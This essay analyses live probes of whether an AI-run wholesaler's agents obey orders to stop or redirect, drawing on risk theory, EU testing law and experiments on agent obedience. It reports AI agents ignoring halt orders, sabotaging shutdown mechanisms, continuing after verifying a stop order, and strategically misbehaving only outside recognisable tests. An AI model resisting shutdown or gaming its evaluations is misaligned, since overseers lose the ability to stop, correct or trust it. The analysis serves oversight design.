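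The first requirement is that the owners have already tried their method for restoring normal operations. Before they order the agents to stop buying, a person should place a small real order with the supplier, using a login and a bank account that the agents do not control. If the password has expired, the owners will find out before they need it. They also need a copy of the agents' notes and standing orders from before the test, because the agents may rebuild their plans around another supplier during the pause.

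A time limit helps only if it works without the agents' cooperation. The owners could ask the bank to block payments to the supplier's known resellers until Friday evening, or book a human buyer for the following Monday. If ending the test requires a second order, and the agents ignore or forget it, they will keep following the test order as the firm's policy.

The owners also need an abort condition, a written rule for when to stop the probe early. It has to be something a person can observe quickly, such as less than three days' stock of an essential product or a single false statement to the supplier. If the owners leave this decision until the probe is running, they will be tempted to let it run longer, because the most worrying behaviour is also the most informative. Whoever watches for the condition should be able to cut off the agents' payments without asking anyone.

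The owners can undo only what outsiders have not yet acted on. Cancelling an order does little harm if the owners reinstate it before the supplier responds. Once the supplier has sold the goods elsewhere or sent its packers home, reinstating the order does not restore the lost week. The supplier's schedule therefore sets the deadline. If it plans production on Thursdays, a test that ends on Wednesday is far easier to reverse than one that ends on Friday. But a shorter test reveals less, because agents that would have started buying through a reseller on the fourth day look obedient in a three-day test.

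### When the risk analysis is wrong

All these precautions lower the chance of serious damage, and an engineer might conclude that little is left. But the engineer's figure is correct only if the analysis behind it is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this as a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument about its risk is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

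A risk report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. In one example, a report puts that chance at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that top journals do, and retraction catches only serious errors that others notice. A safety argument for an American particle collider had about 30 steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw. The argument did contain a flaw, and the collider ran for five years before anyone noticed. *Judicial Review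 of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of odds below one in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. Any plausible estimate of the chance that the physicist's reasoning was mistaken would be far higher.

Ord and colleagues distinguish modelling errors from errors of theory and calculation, and their example of a modelling error is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test. American weapons designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers made this error even though they understood the relevant physics and knew the stakes, which is discouraging for anyone who must predict what a set of AI agents will do.

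Suppose the wholesaler's engineers estimate a one in 10,000 chance that a live probe does $2,000,000 of harm to outsiders. The owners think there is a 10% chance that the engineers overlooked something, such as an automatic link between the agents and a customer's system, and that if they did, the chance of the harm is 10%. The total chance of the harm is then about 1%, almost all of it from the possible oversight. These figures are invented like the others, but a 10% chance of an oversight is not unreasonably high. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use.

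An oversight could also mean that the true risk is lower than the engineers think. Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already tiny, almost any alternative is higher. By the same reasoning, the correction barely affects moderate probabilities, so it gives the owners no reason to raise or lower the 10% chance of disobedience. An extra one-in-a-million chance of losing $2,000,000 doesn't matter either, because it adds only $2 to the expected loss. The correction matters for the wholesaler because the chance of an oversight is large, and at a collider because the stakes are enormous.

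Taken too far, this way of thinking could forbid everything, since any act might conceivably end in disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this worry, usually called "Pascal's mugging", does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues argue that when no plausible mechanism connects an act to a disaster, as with dropping a pencil, not acting is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel. There are plausible mechanisms for harm both in running a live test and in leaving the organization untested.

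### Charging the probe for harm to outsiders

A 1% chance of causing $2,000,000 in harm adds $20,000 to the expected cost of every live probe. A sandbox test adds no such cost, assuming the sandbox is sealed.

| | No charge | $20,000 charge |
|---|---|---|
| Net value, sandbox only | $27,250 | $27,250 |
| Net value, live only | $30,750 | $10,750 |
| Net value, sandbox, then live after a pass | $40,188 | $21,888 |
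| Chance of disobedience at which a live probe pays | 3.6% to 25.6% | 7.8% to 21.7% |

After a sandbox pass, the chance of disobedience is 6.6%, below the new lower limit, so the live probe is no longer worth running and the owners should stop at the sandbox. But this result reverses if the charge falls below about $14,100, which corresponds to a 0.7% chance of the harm, and nobody can tell 0.7% from 1% for an organization that has never undergone such a test.

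The owners would do better to lower the probability of the harm than to argue about it. Ord and colleagues recommend using independent arguments, so that if one fails the next still holds, and having a "red" team try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team tries to assess it objectively. For the wholesaler, a second safeguard could be a limit that the bank places on all payments and messages to its systems, whatever the agents' software does. If this safeguard also has a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, and the two flaws are unrelated, the chance of the harm falls to about 0.11% and the charge to $2,200, which makes the live probe worth adding again. If one technician set up both safeguards from the same outdated list of accounts, the flaws are related and the owners gain much less from the second safeguard.

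If the whole 1% reflected doubt about whether the supplier could survive a lost week, and the supplier's accounts would settle the question, the owners could also read the accounts before testing. In 99 cases out of 100 they would go on to the full plan, and in the other they would use only the sandbox. This raises the expected net value from $27,250 to about $40,100, so reading the accounts is worth up to $12,800. That gain is a small-firm example of Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value.

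So far, the calculation has counted harm to outsiders only from the test. Undetected disobedience can hurt them too, for instance if the organization keeps shipping contaminated goods after the owners have ordered it to stop. If such an emergency would cost outsiders an average of $100,000, on top of the owners' $1,000,000, the live probe is again worth running after a pass, even with the $20,000 charge. Owners who count outsiders' losses from testing but not from undetected disobedience will test too little. The opposite mistake is easier to make, since anyone who wants to run a test can say it will protect the public.

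### May the owners add up gains and losses to different people?

With the second safeguard in place, adding the live probe gains the owners about $12,900 and exposes outsiders to an expected loss of about $2,000. A simple sum of the two favors going ahead. Welfare economists have long defended such sums with the Kaldor–Hicks test, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. A more practical defense is that every lorry the wholesaler sends out puts strangers at some risk, and a firm that needed permission from each of them could not trade.

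The lorry is not quite the same, though, because people put at risk by other firms' lorries also receive goods by lorry, so they share in the benefits over time. The supplier gets nothing from learning whether the wholesaler's agents obey their owners. Anyone who thinks such a one-sided risk needs permission will consider the $12,900 irrelevant until the supplier agrees.

Asking third parties for permission can spoil a test that works best as a surprise. If the owners write to the supplier about next week's pause, the supplier may mention it in an email that the agents read. The owners could instead offer the supplier better terms in return for a contract clause that lets the wholesaler stop buying for up to a week once a year without giving a reason. The supplier would then have consented to the risk without knowing the date. But this kind of consent covers only people the owners can identify,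 so it leaves out the supplier's packers and the shops that run out of stock.

The owners could promise to compensate the others, but the firm can pay only what it has. If the wholesaler has $500,000 and causes $2,000,000 of harm, outsiders bear three-quarters of it. The owners then weigh an expected cost of $5,000 instead of the full $20,000, and will run a live probe that they would have skipped if they had to pay in full. Insurance bought before the test would correct this, if an insurer is willing to price a risk with no history. Money is also a poor remedy for some harms, including the food poisoning that worried Karakaya at the Stockholm café.

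A fixed ceiling does not depend on the owners' wealth. It forbids any probe with more than, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of seriously harming outsiders, whatever the owners would learn. The people who want the test usually also estimate its benefits, and a ceiling leaves them less room to talk themselves into it. But it can give strange results, such as forbidding the probe with two safeguards, which has a 0.11% chance of serious harm, even though the expected gain is six times the expected harm. It also relies on the same uncertain estimates. Ord and colleagues consider a collider that could destroy the Earth, with a safety argument that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. They show that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They see no basis for such confidence without a further argument.

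These positions conflict less in practice than in principle because they suit different outsiders. The owners can get consent from a few regular suppliers through their contracts, but not from thousands of customers. Those customers need an insured right to compensation and a limit on the risk they face. The owners can then choose among the remaining probes by adding up the gains and losses of each.

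### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act combines several of these conditions in its rules for "testing in real-world conditions". The rules apply to high-risk systems, which include some that affect people's safety or rights, before they go on the market. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141*, an explanatory passage in the Act, lists the main safeguards. Developers must give a public authority a testing plan, register the test and have competent staff oversee it. They must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. They may test for up to six months and extend this once by another six if they notify the authority beforehand and explain why. The Act does not release them from liability for damage to third parties.

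Under the Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61*, people who take part must freely give informed consent before the test. They must first understand its nature and objectives and any inconvenience it may cause them. Recital 141 makes an exception where asking for consent would prevent the test, but only in law enforcement.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened the range of systems that developers may test in this way, but did not change the rules on consent, reversal and time limits. The rules previously covered only a list of sensitive uses, and now also cover AI in many products that already have their own EU safety laws. A new Article 60a lets member states allow live tests of AI in a further group of products, including vehicles and aircraft, if the developer and the authority agree on a testing plan. The amending law appeared in the EU's official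 journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The testing changes have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

The same law gives member states until August 2027 to set up "AI regulatory sandboxes", programs in which developers work under a regulator's supervision. Despite the name, these programs may include tests on real people.

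Little of this would bind the wholesaler. Its buying agents are probably not high-risk, and they are already at work, while the rules cover tests before launch. The supplier would have no right to refuse, because the Act's definition of a test subject, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, covers only natural persons. The rules are more useful as a model for a probe's terms. They come closer to covering an organization whose agents hire and dismiss people, since recruitment is one of the Act's sensitive uses.

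Financial law makes some live tests compulsory. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration tests, in which hired attackers copy the methods of real ones. The tests target a firm's "critical live production systems", and only firms that the regulator selects must take part, according to *DORA*, a page by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. Selected firms must do so at least every three years, though the authority can change the frequency, according to Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*. The detailed standard, which Springlex (2025) reproduces, follows TIBER-EU, an earlier European framework for such tests. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks, according to an unofficial guide, DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*.

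DORA shows that legislators will sometimes accept the risks of a live test for what it reveals. A bank's customers face those risks without each agreeing to the test, but unlike the wholesaler's supplier, they also gain if the bank repairs a weakness before criminals find it. The danger in a bank's test comes largely from the hired attackers, who will stop when the bank tells them to, but in a redirection probe it comes from the agents, and the owners don't know whether the agents will stop when told to.

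## Why repeated probes tell less

If the wholesaler passes the sandboxed probe and then the live one, the chance that it is disobedient falls from 10% to about 0.7%, because 6 disobedient firms and about 812 obedient ones out of the original 1,000 would pass both. Owners who learned so much from the live probe may want to run it regularly.

Repeating the live probe straight away would waste money. A failure would raise the chance of disobedience from 0.7% to only about 11.7%, below the 15% at which restructuring pays, so the owners would carry on whatever the result. The second probe therefore has an EVSI of zero, while its hazard is about $12,100, mostly lost sales. Planning further live probes after a failure would not make the second worthwhile, because even perfect information is currently worth only about $6,200, less than the hazard of the second probe alone.

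Repeated tests of a steel beam would also yield less information each time, because earlier results leave less to find out. Testing an AI-run organization has further problems because its agents share a model, keep notes and may learn what a test looks like.

### What a clean record proves

The example assumes that an organization is either obedient or disobedient. A real one might obey most unwelcome orders and ignore a few, and its owners would want to know how often it ignores them. Surgeons have a similar problem when they estimate the death rate of a new operation that has not yet killed anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave them a simple formula, the rule of three. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. At that rate, n trials would pass without a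 failure about one time in 20.

The approximation works for more than about 30 trials. For shorter records, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The limit is 5% after 60 passes, 26% after ten and 78% after two. The 78% is far above the wholesaler's 0.7% because it leaves out the owners' initial belief that nine organizations in ten obey.

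Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean tests, as Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint. That is about ten times the 29 live probes that were already too many for the wholesaler. Rarer failures are even harder to rule out. In one of Kaur's examples, 520 clean tests reduce the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by less than a quarter.

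Kaur also shows that the number of tests matters less than how differently the two kinds of system perform in them. If a bad system fails each test with probability q₁ and a good one with probability q₀, n independent passes multiply the odds that the system is bad by:

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

A pass in the wholesaler's live probe divides the odds of disobedience by 9.5, and a pass in the sandbox divides them by about 1.6. Five independent sandbox passes would therefore lower the odds about as much as one live pass.

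The owners could cheaply replace the live probe by running the sandbox five times and restructuring after two or more failures. They would wait for a second failure because a single one leaves the chance of disobedience at about 12%. If the runs' errors were independent, this plan would catch 66% of disobedient organizations, raise false alarms for 2% of obedient ones and net about $53,300 before running costs. The best plan with a live probe nets $40,200. So nearly all of the case for a live probe in this example depends on sandbox runs repeating the same mistakes.

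### Sixty tests that count as five

They probably do repeat them. Every run uses the same agents, the same simulated supplier and the same engineers' idea of what disobedience looks like. Survey statisticians have a correction for this kind of overlap, because members of one household tend to give similar answers. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply it to language models that attempt the same problem many times. If r is the correlation between the results of any two attempts, n attempts are worth only this many independent ones:

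n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between tests were 0.2, an invented figure, 60 tests would count as 4.7 independent tests. The first ten would count as 3.6, and the other fifty would add only 1.1. The total can never exceed one divided by the correlation, which is five in this case. When the correlation is perfect, any number of tests counts as one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this point about groups of related questions in language-model tests.

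Bay and Yearick note that the formula is exact only for estimating an average success rate, so it is a rough guide for a clean record. Suppose the sandbox's detection rate varies among disobedient organizations, with an average of 40% and a correlation of 0.2, following the beta distribution that Bay and Yearick use for problem difficulty. A disobedient organization would then pass all 60 runs about 0.6% of the time, as often as it would pass ten independent runs. Ten is more than the formula's estimate of five, but still far fewer than 60.

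Owners learn more by varying the tests than by adding similar ones. If using different orders, suppliers and test builders lowered the correlation between tests to 0.05, ten tests would count as 6.9 independent tests, which is more than any number of tests could provide at a correlation of 0.2. Owners could stop one purchase, reverse another and send a third order through a different agent. Each order should still be unwelcome.

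### When the agents can recognize a test

The correction for correlation treats agents as passive, like households in a survey. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if the AI chooses its behaviour with the tests in mind. In its example, a company tests a coding assistant 1,000 times and deploys it, for 10,000 uses, only if every test is clean. The company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would prefer to write insecure code once deployed.

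In a naive analysis, a misaligned assistant has a fixed 1% chance of writing insecure code on each task. It would pass 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, so passing them all would lower the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

A strategic assistant would not keep to 1%. Suppose it cannot tell tests from real use and does not remember earlier tests, so it has to choose one probability of misbehaving for every occasion. Misbehaving more often gains it more once in use, but makes it less likely to get there. If it values misbehaving on a real task at 1, complying at u and not being deployed at 0, its best probability of misbehaving after N tests is:

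p = 1 − [1 / (1 − u)] × [N / (N + 1)]

If u is zero, meaning the assistant is indifferent between complying and not being used, p is about 1 in 1,000. The assistant then has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and if it does, it commits about 10 harmful acts in 10,000 uses. The same formula can be used to calculate the effect of shorter series of tests.

| Tests | Chance that a misaligned AI passes all of them | Harmful acts in 10,000 uses if it passes | Chance of misalignment after a clean record, starting from 50% |
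|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5,000 | 33% |
| 10 | 39% | 909 | 28% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 10 | 27% |

The last 990 tests hardly improve detection, because the assistant misbehaves less often as the number of tests grows. They mainly reduce the damage it causes after passing.

The 37% figure depends on u being exactly zero. If complying is worth even a thousandth as much to the assistant as misbehaving, its best plan is never to misbehave. If it dislikes complying as much as it likes misbehaving, it misbehaves about half the time, and 1,000 tests are almost certain to catch it.

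The result changes if the assistant can recognize real use. If it always can, it complies in every test and misbehaves afterwards, so extra tests add nothing. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that only sometimes sees an unmistakable sign of whether it is in a test or in real use, a model they take from an appendix to *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024). With u at zero, the appendix's formula implies that one such sign in every 1,000 real uses is enough to make the assistant pass all 1,000 tests for certain and wait for the signs. It still commits about 10 harmful acts.

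The wholesaler's agents could easily find signs that an order is real. An order to drop a supplier over contaminated goods comes with a call from a food inspector, emails from lawyers and perhaps a news report, while a test that orders an unexplained one-week pause comes with none of these. Chen and colleagues prove that enough tests will still expose a misaligned AI if every sign of real use can also appear in a test. A sandbox can include a forged inspector's letter, but the owners of a live firm could not spread a false contamination story without harming the supplier.

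The proof also relies on the AI forgetting earlier tests. Engineers can reset a sandboxed copy to the same state before each run, but wiping the working agents' notes would disrupt the business, so the agents in a live probe will usually remember the previous one.

Selection can have the same effect even if no agent reasons about tests. Kovařík and colleagues recall an experiment in which researchers tried to prevent digital organisms from replicating fast by checking their replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate fast in every episode except those. Owners apply the same pressure when they replace agents that fail a probe and keep those that pass. Repeating a probe also cannot expose behaviour that the owners never notice. If they don't know that a reseller carries the supplier's goods, they will miss purchases from it in every test.

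These models go back to *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), which studies games where one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another before acting. The models assume that the AI finds its best plan, which may be unrealistic. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on problems that included agents facing simulated tests. A popular commercial solver found the best plan only in tiny cases, although faster methods found plans that small changes could not improve. Real agents may therefore be clumsier and easier to catch than the unusually capable schemer in these models.

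A live probe can be a poor choice, even if it remains safe, when agents learn to recognize it. Suppose the wholesaler's agents recognize so many live probes that detection falls from 90% to 50%, and the damage from a disobedient organization falls in proportion, to about $167,000. The live probe's net value then drops from $30,750 to about $10,100, below the sandbox's $27,250. Adding a live probe after a sandbox pass would be worth only about $500 to the owners.

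### When real orders look like drills

Repeated probes may also make the organization slower to respond to genuine orders. Nurses who hear needless monitor alarms all day can become slower to react, a problem that hospitals call alarm fatigue.

How far this applies to AI agents depends on why people stop reacting. People stop noticing a sound when it is repeated often enough. Repetition does not dull a language model's response in this way, and if its notes do not mention the previous nine orders, it reads the tenth as if it were the first. People also infer from experience that most alarms are false, and agents that keep notes can draw the same conclusion. That conclusion could spread faster in an AI-run organization than among nurses, since one agent's note may reach all the others within seconds.

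A drill also differs from a false alarm in that an agent fails a drill by ignoring it, whereas ignoring a false alarm does no harm. Agents that suspect a drill may therefore obey promptly, but in a way that suits only a drill. For example, if the last three pauses all ended on a Monday, they may book a double delivery for the following Monday and promise customers that the goods will soon be back. That delivery would be dangerous if the goods really were contaminated.

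An agent that cared only about the owners' money would have little reason to ignore orders after a few drills. With the example's figures, obeying a needless order costs about $10,000 and ignoring a genuine one costs $1,000,000, so obeying loses less money on average as long as more than 1 order in 100 is genuine. An agent that pursues a sales target could still use past drills as a reason to wait. If a probe raises the chance that the firm ignores its next genuine order by one percentage point, the expected cost is $10,000, the same as the sales lost to the probe itself.

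The owners can reduce this problem by testing with orders they want carried out anyway. They might order a pause in purchases when the warehouse is full, or while they negotiate new terms with the supplier. The agents then learn that such orders have a purpose, and the organization loses fewer sales during the probe. But the owners still have to find an order the agents would resist.

### Tests that deter

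There are also good reasons to keep testing. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) describes an AI agent that can either invest a user's money, which it values at 1, or steal it, which it values at 3. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation that it cannot tell from reality, and withholds the money if it steals there. Without the simulation, the agent would certainly steal. With it, the agent's best plan is to steal with probability 1/4, so it steals real money about 19% of the time.

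With two simulations instead of one, the same calculation gives a probability of zero. The agent invests every time, because the extra risk of losing the assignment outweighs the gain from stealing. The user learns nothing from the two passes, since an honest agent would also pass, but the money is safe as long as the agent can't tell the simulations from the real assignment. The owners would have to add the benefit of this protection to the EVSI.

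Chen and colleagues show that testers can make up for an AI's memory of past tests by making the number of tests unpredictable. Suppose a company picks a random number from zero to nine, runs that many tests, and deploys the AI if it passes them all. An AI that strongly dislikes complying does best by misbehaving at the first opportunity, which is a test nine times in ten.

The company must keep to the draw, even when it draws zero and is tempted to run a test anyway rather than deploy an untested AI. An AI that expects the company to give in will conclude that its first task is a test and behave. Chen and colleagues prove that without a binding commitment, tests of an AI that remembers them do no good in this model, where the AI would rather stay undeployed than comply. The result is purely theoretical, and it concerns whether to deploy an AI, while the wholesaler's agents are already at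 work. But the problem of commitment carries over. If agents know that the owners always cancel probes in the busy season, they can disobey in December without being caught by one. An outside auditor could draw the dates and hold the owners to them.

Deterrence also depends on what happens after a failure. Chen and colleagues note that a misaligned AI may be less restrained if it expects a successor with similar goals. If a wholesaler would replace a disobedient buying agent with a new copy of the same model and give it the same profit target, the agent has less reason to obey.

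### Organizations change after they pass

Passing a test shows how the organization behaved on the day of the test. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a later software update. HP had programmed the change to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect. An AI-run organization can change without anyone planning it, as its agents' notes accumulate, the owners raise the profit target or the developer replaces the underlying model.

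Suppose an obedient organization has a 2% chance of turning disobedient each quarter. After the wholesaler has passed twice, the chance that it is disobedient is 0.7%. That chance rises to 2.7% after one quarter and 4.7% after two, and a new live probe is worth its risk once it exceeds 3.6%. The table shows the net value of a new live probe in the original example, with the $20,000 charge for possible harm to outsiders, and with agents that recognize enough probes to cut detection to 50%.

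| Quarters since the live pass | Chance of disobedience | Original example | With the $20,000 charge | With 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | −$12,100 | −$32,100 | −$11,100 |
| 1 | 2.7% | −$4,400 | −$24,400 | −$10,000 |
| 2 | 4.7% | $5,000 | −$15,000 | −$4,600 |
| 3 | 6.6% | $14,200 | −$5,800 | $600 |
| 4 | 8.4% | $23,200 | $3,200 | $5,800 |

A new live probe is first worth its risk after two quarters in the original example, after four with the charge, and after three with weaker detection. The 2% is a guess, and the wait depends heavily on it. In the original example, the wait would be three quarters at 1% a quarter and one quarter at 4%.

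The sandbox test becomes useful again after a single quarter, because a failure would then raise the chance of disobedience to about 18%, high enough to justify a live probe. If sandbox errors were independent between quarters, a pass every quarter would keep the chance at or below 3.5%, and the owners would never need another routine live probe. They should not count on this, because disobedient agents that passed the sandbox test in March will probably pass it again in June.

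A sudden change calls for an immediate review, even if none is scheduled. If the developer replaces the model behind the agents, the earlier passes are mostly evidence about agents that no longer run the firm. The owners may have to return to an estimate near the original 10% and start again with the sandbox.

### A rule for stopping

Before every live probe, the owners should update their estimate of the chance of disobedience to reflect past results, the time since the last test and any changes to the agents. They should also lower the assumed detection rate if the agents may have learned to recognize probes, and count any harm the probe could do to outsiders or to the firm's response to genuine orders. They should run the probe only if its net value, including any deterrence, is positive and at least as high as that of any safer plan, such as another sandbox run or immediate restructuring.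 Otherwise, they should stop live testing until the estimate or the agents change enough to alter that decision.

The wholesaler in the original example would therefore wait one quarter after the two passes before a sandbox run, and at least two quarters before any second live probe. The agents would soon learn a fixed six-month cycle, so the owners should let the auditor pick the week of the live probe at random from the months after the second quarter.

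## Experiments on stopping and redirecting AI agents

The 10% chance that the wholesaler would disobey is invented. Researchers have measured how often AI agents ignore an order to stop or change course, and the owners can use the results to make a better guess. Most of these tests involve one agent doing a short computer task, so they are better evidence about a single buying agent than about the organization around it.

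### Noticing an order and obeying it

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents stop in the middle of a job. Each agent logged in to a server and checked the server's health, usually by looking at disk space, memory, load and the busiest processes. The agent could only read information. After its first or second command, it received a message with instructions to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

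In half the trials, the message arrived in the conversation, where the agent gets its instructions. In the other half, it appeared at the end of a command's output, as if the server had sent it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, did not stop in any of 40 trials. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job.

The channel did affect whether the agents noticed the order. When it was in the command output, none of the 20 final reports mentioned it. When it was in the conversation, all 20 did, sometimes with an apology, but only after the agents had finished the job. Reports measure noticing imperfectly, since an agent could see an order and not mention it. Owners who run a probe should still record noticing and obeying separately, because the remedies differ. Sending the next order through a better channel could help if the wholesaler's agents never noticed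 the supplier order, but not if they noticed it and kept buying.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better. With the order in the command output, it stopped in 16 of 20 trials (80%). It mentioned the order in 19 trials but carried on in three of them. With only 20 trials, its true rate of stopping could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. GPT-4o-mini again did not stop in any trial.

The ranking reversed in a separate experiment, in which a notice at login told AI agents to stay out before they had started work. GPT-4o-mini turned back in all 20 trials, but Gemini did so in only 11. An agent's willingness to decline new work is therefore poor evidence that it will abandon work already under way. The wholesaler's agents might agree not to open an account with a new supplier, yet keep placing standing orders with an old one.

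Munirathinam also tried enforcing the order with software outside the model, which scanned everything the agent read and ended its run as soon as the halt message appeared. Across six models, the software stopped all 120 runs with a halt message and none of the 60 runs without one. Without enforcement, the same models stopped in only 28 of 120 runs, 20 of which were Gemini's. Because the software cannot fail once the message reaches it, the perfect score shows only that the mechanism worked with six different models on a mock task.

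*The Law of Stop* (2026) similarly argues that regulators should rely on permissions that limit what a system can do, and on outside controls that do not need its cooperation. The wholesaler's owners have such a control if their bank can block payments. But a block can only stop the agents. If the owners also want the agents to find a new supplier and deal honestly with the old one, they still need the agents' cooperation.

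These experiments were small, and most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. The task also gave the agents little reason to stop, since finishing the check would hurt nobody. Munirathinam concedes that some agents may have been finishing their work rather than defying the order. An agent may have good reason to distrust a command in a server's output, because an outsider could have planted it there.

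### What newer models do

In the best-known experiments on shutdown resistance, from 2025, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish warned agents that their computer would shut down before they could finish a task. Munirathinam reports that across more than 100,000 trials, several models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, in some cases up to 97% of the time, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

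Current models mostly stop when they can confirm that the order is genuine. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point, inserted an order to stop and observed the next response. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six versions of the order at ten points in each, making 63,000 trials in all. Two-thirds of the material came from standard tests of programming and command-line work, and the rest from real software developers' sessions.

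When the agents could check a digital signature to see whether the order came from their trusted operator, they failed to comply in 0.8% of the programming tests, 3.6% of the command-line tests and 1.4% of the developer sessions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in all three. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones, because these agents had no shutdown mechanism to sabotage.

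Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a third set, they planted a fake stop order in files or query results that the agent read while working. The agent should ignore such an order. The table gives the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without check | Stopped for a planted fake order |
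|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 always complied when it could check an order's signature, but did not comply in 23% of the tests where it couldn't. It was also one of the hardest models to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine order but usually obeyed a fake one. A wholesaler whose agents cannot verify orders may therefore have to choose between agents that sometimes ignore its owners and agents that fraudsters can easily halt. Setting up a verified channel for orders before a live test avoids much of this problem.

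Some agents confirmed that the order was genuine and still carried on. These cases made up 61% of the failures in the developer sessions, or just under 1% of all responses there. Kimi K3, for example, verified an order and then asked to postpone the shutdown because it had finished a repair but not submitted it. When another order included a warning that Kimi K3 had used 95% of its budget, the model took this as a reason to hurry. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations may not be the real causes, but the explanations resemble what a buying agent might say about a half-completed purchase.

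The wording of the order also mattered. In the developer sessions, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop. Across all models, agents failed least often in every type of work when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task, perhaps because they then had no reason to finish. The wholesaler's owners might get more obedience if they lowered the profit target for the week when they ordered the pause, but the order would then conflict less with the target and be a weaker test.

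Most disobedience in the programming and command-line tests was silent. A formal refusal or request for delay appeared in 17% of the failures in the programming tests and 29% in the command-line tests. In most of the others, the agent issued its next command. Owners who wait for their agents to object would miss these cases, so they need to check the payments.

Even if the failure rate in these tests is low, an agent that agrees to stop may start again an hour later. The researchers would not have seen this, because they recorded only the agent's immediate response, or the one after a signature check, and blocked any further commands. The tests also could not detect an agent that keeps its operator from giving the order at all, for instance by hiding bad news.

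### Changing course

Redirected agents often have to do something different, which is harder than stopping. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested redirection with 165 tasks on websites that included an online shop, a forum and a map service. About 60% of the way through a task, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition.

Six models attempted the tasks. When the user added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, met the final request about 55% of the time and the worst, Mistral Large 3, about 23%. Agents that adapted usually did so within about ten actions, and more time rarely helped the others. When the user corrected a mistake, success depended almost entirely on whether the agent incorporated the change. But when the user withdrew a condition, an agent that stuck to its old plan often met the looser request anyway.

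None of the changes gave the agents a reason to resist, so the failures are better evidence of limited skill than of disobedience. The study also doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the change, because the comparison runs never received the new information. Some of the tasks may have been too hard for these models even if they had received the full request at the start.

In an emergency, an agent that is unable to rearrange its purchases is almost as dangerous to the wholesaler as one that refuses to. But the owners would fix the two problems differently. A more capable model might help if the agent is confused, but it could make things worse if the agent is disobedient.

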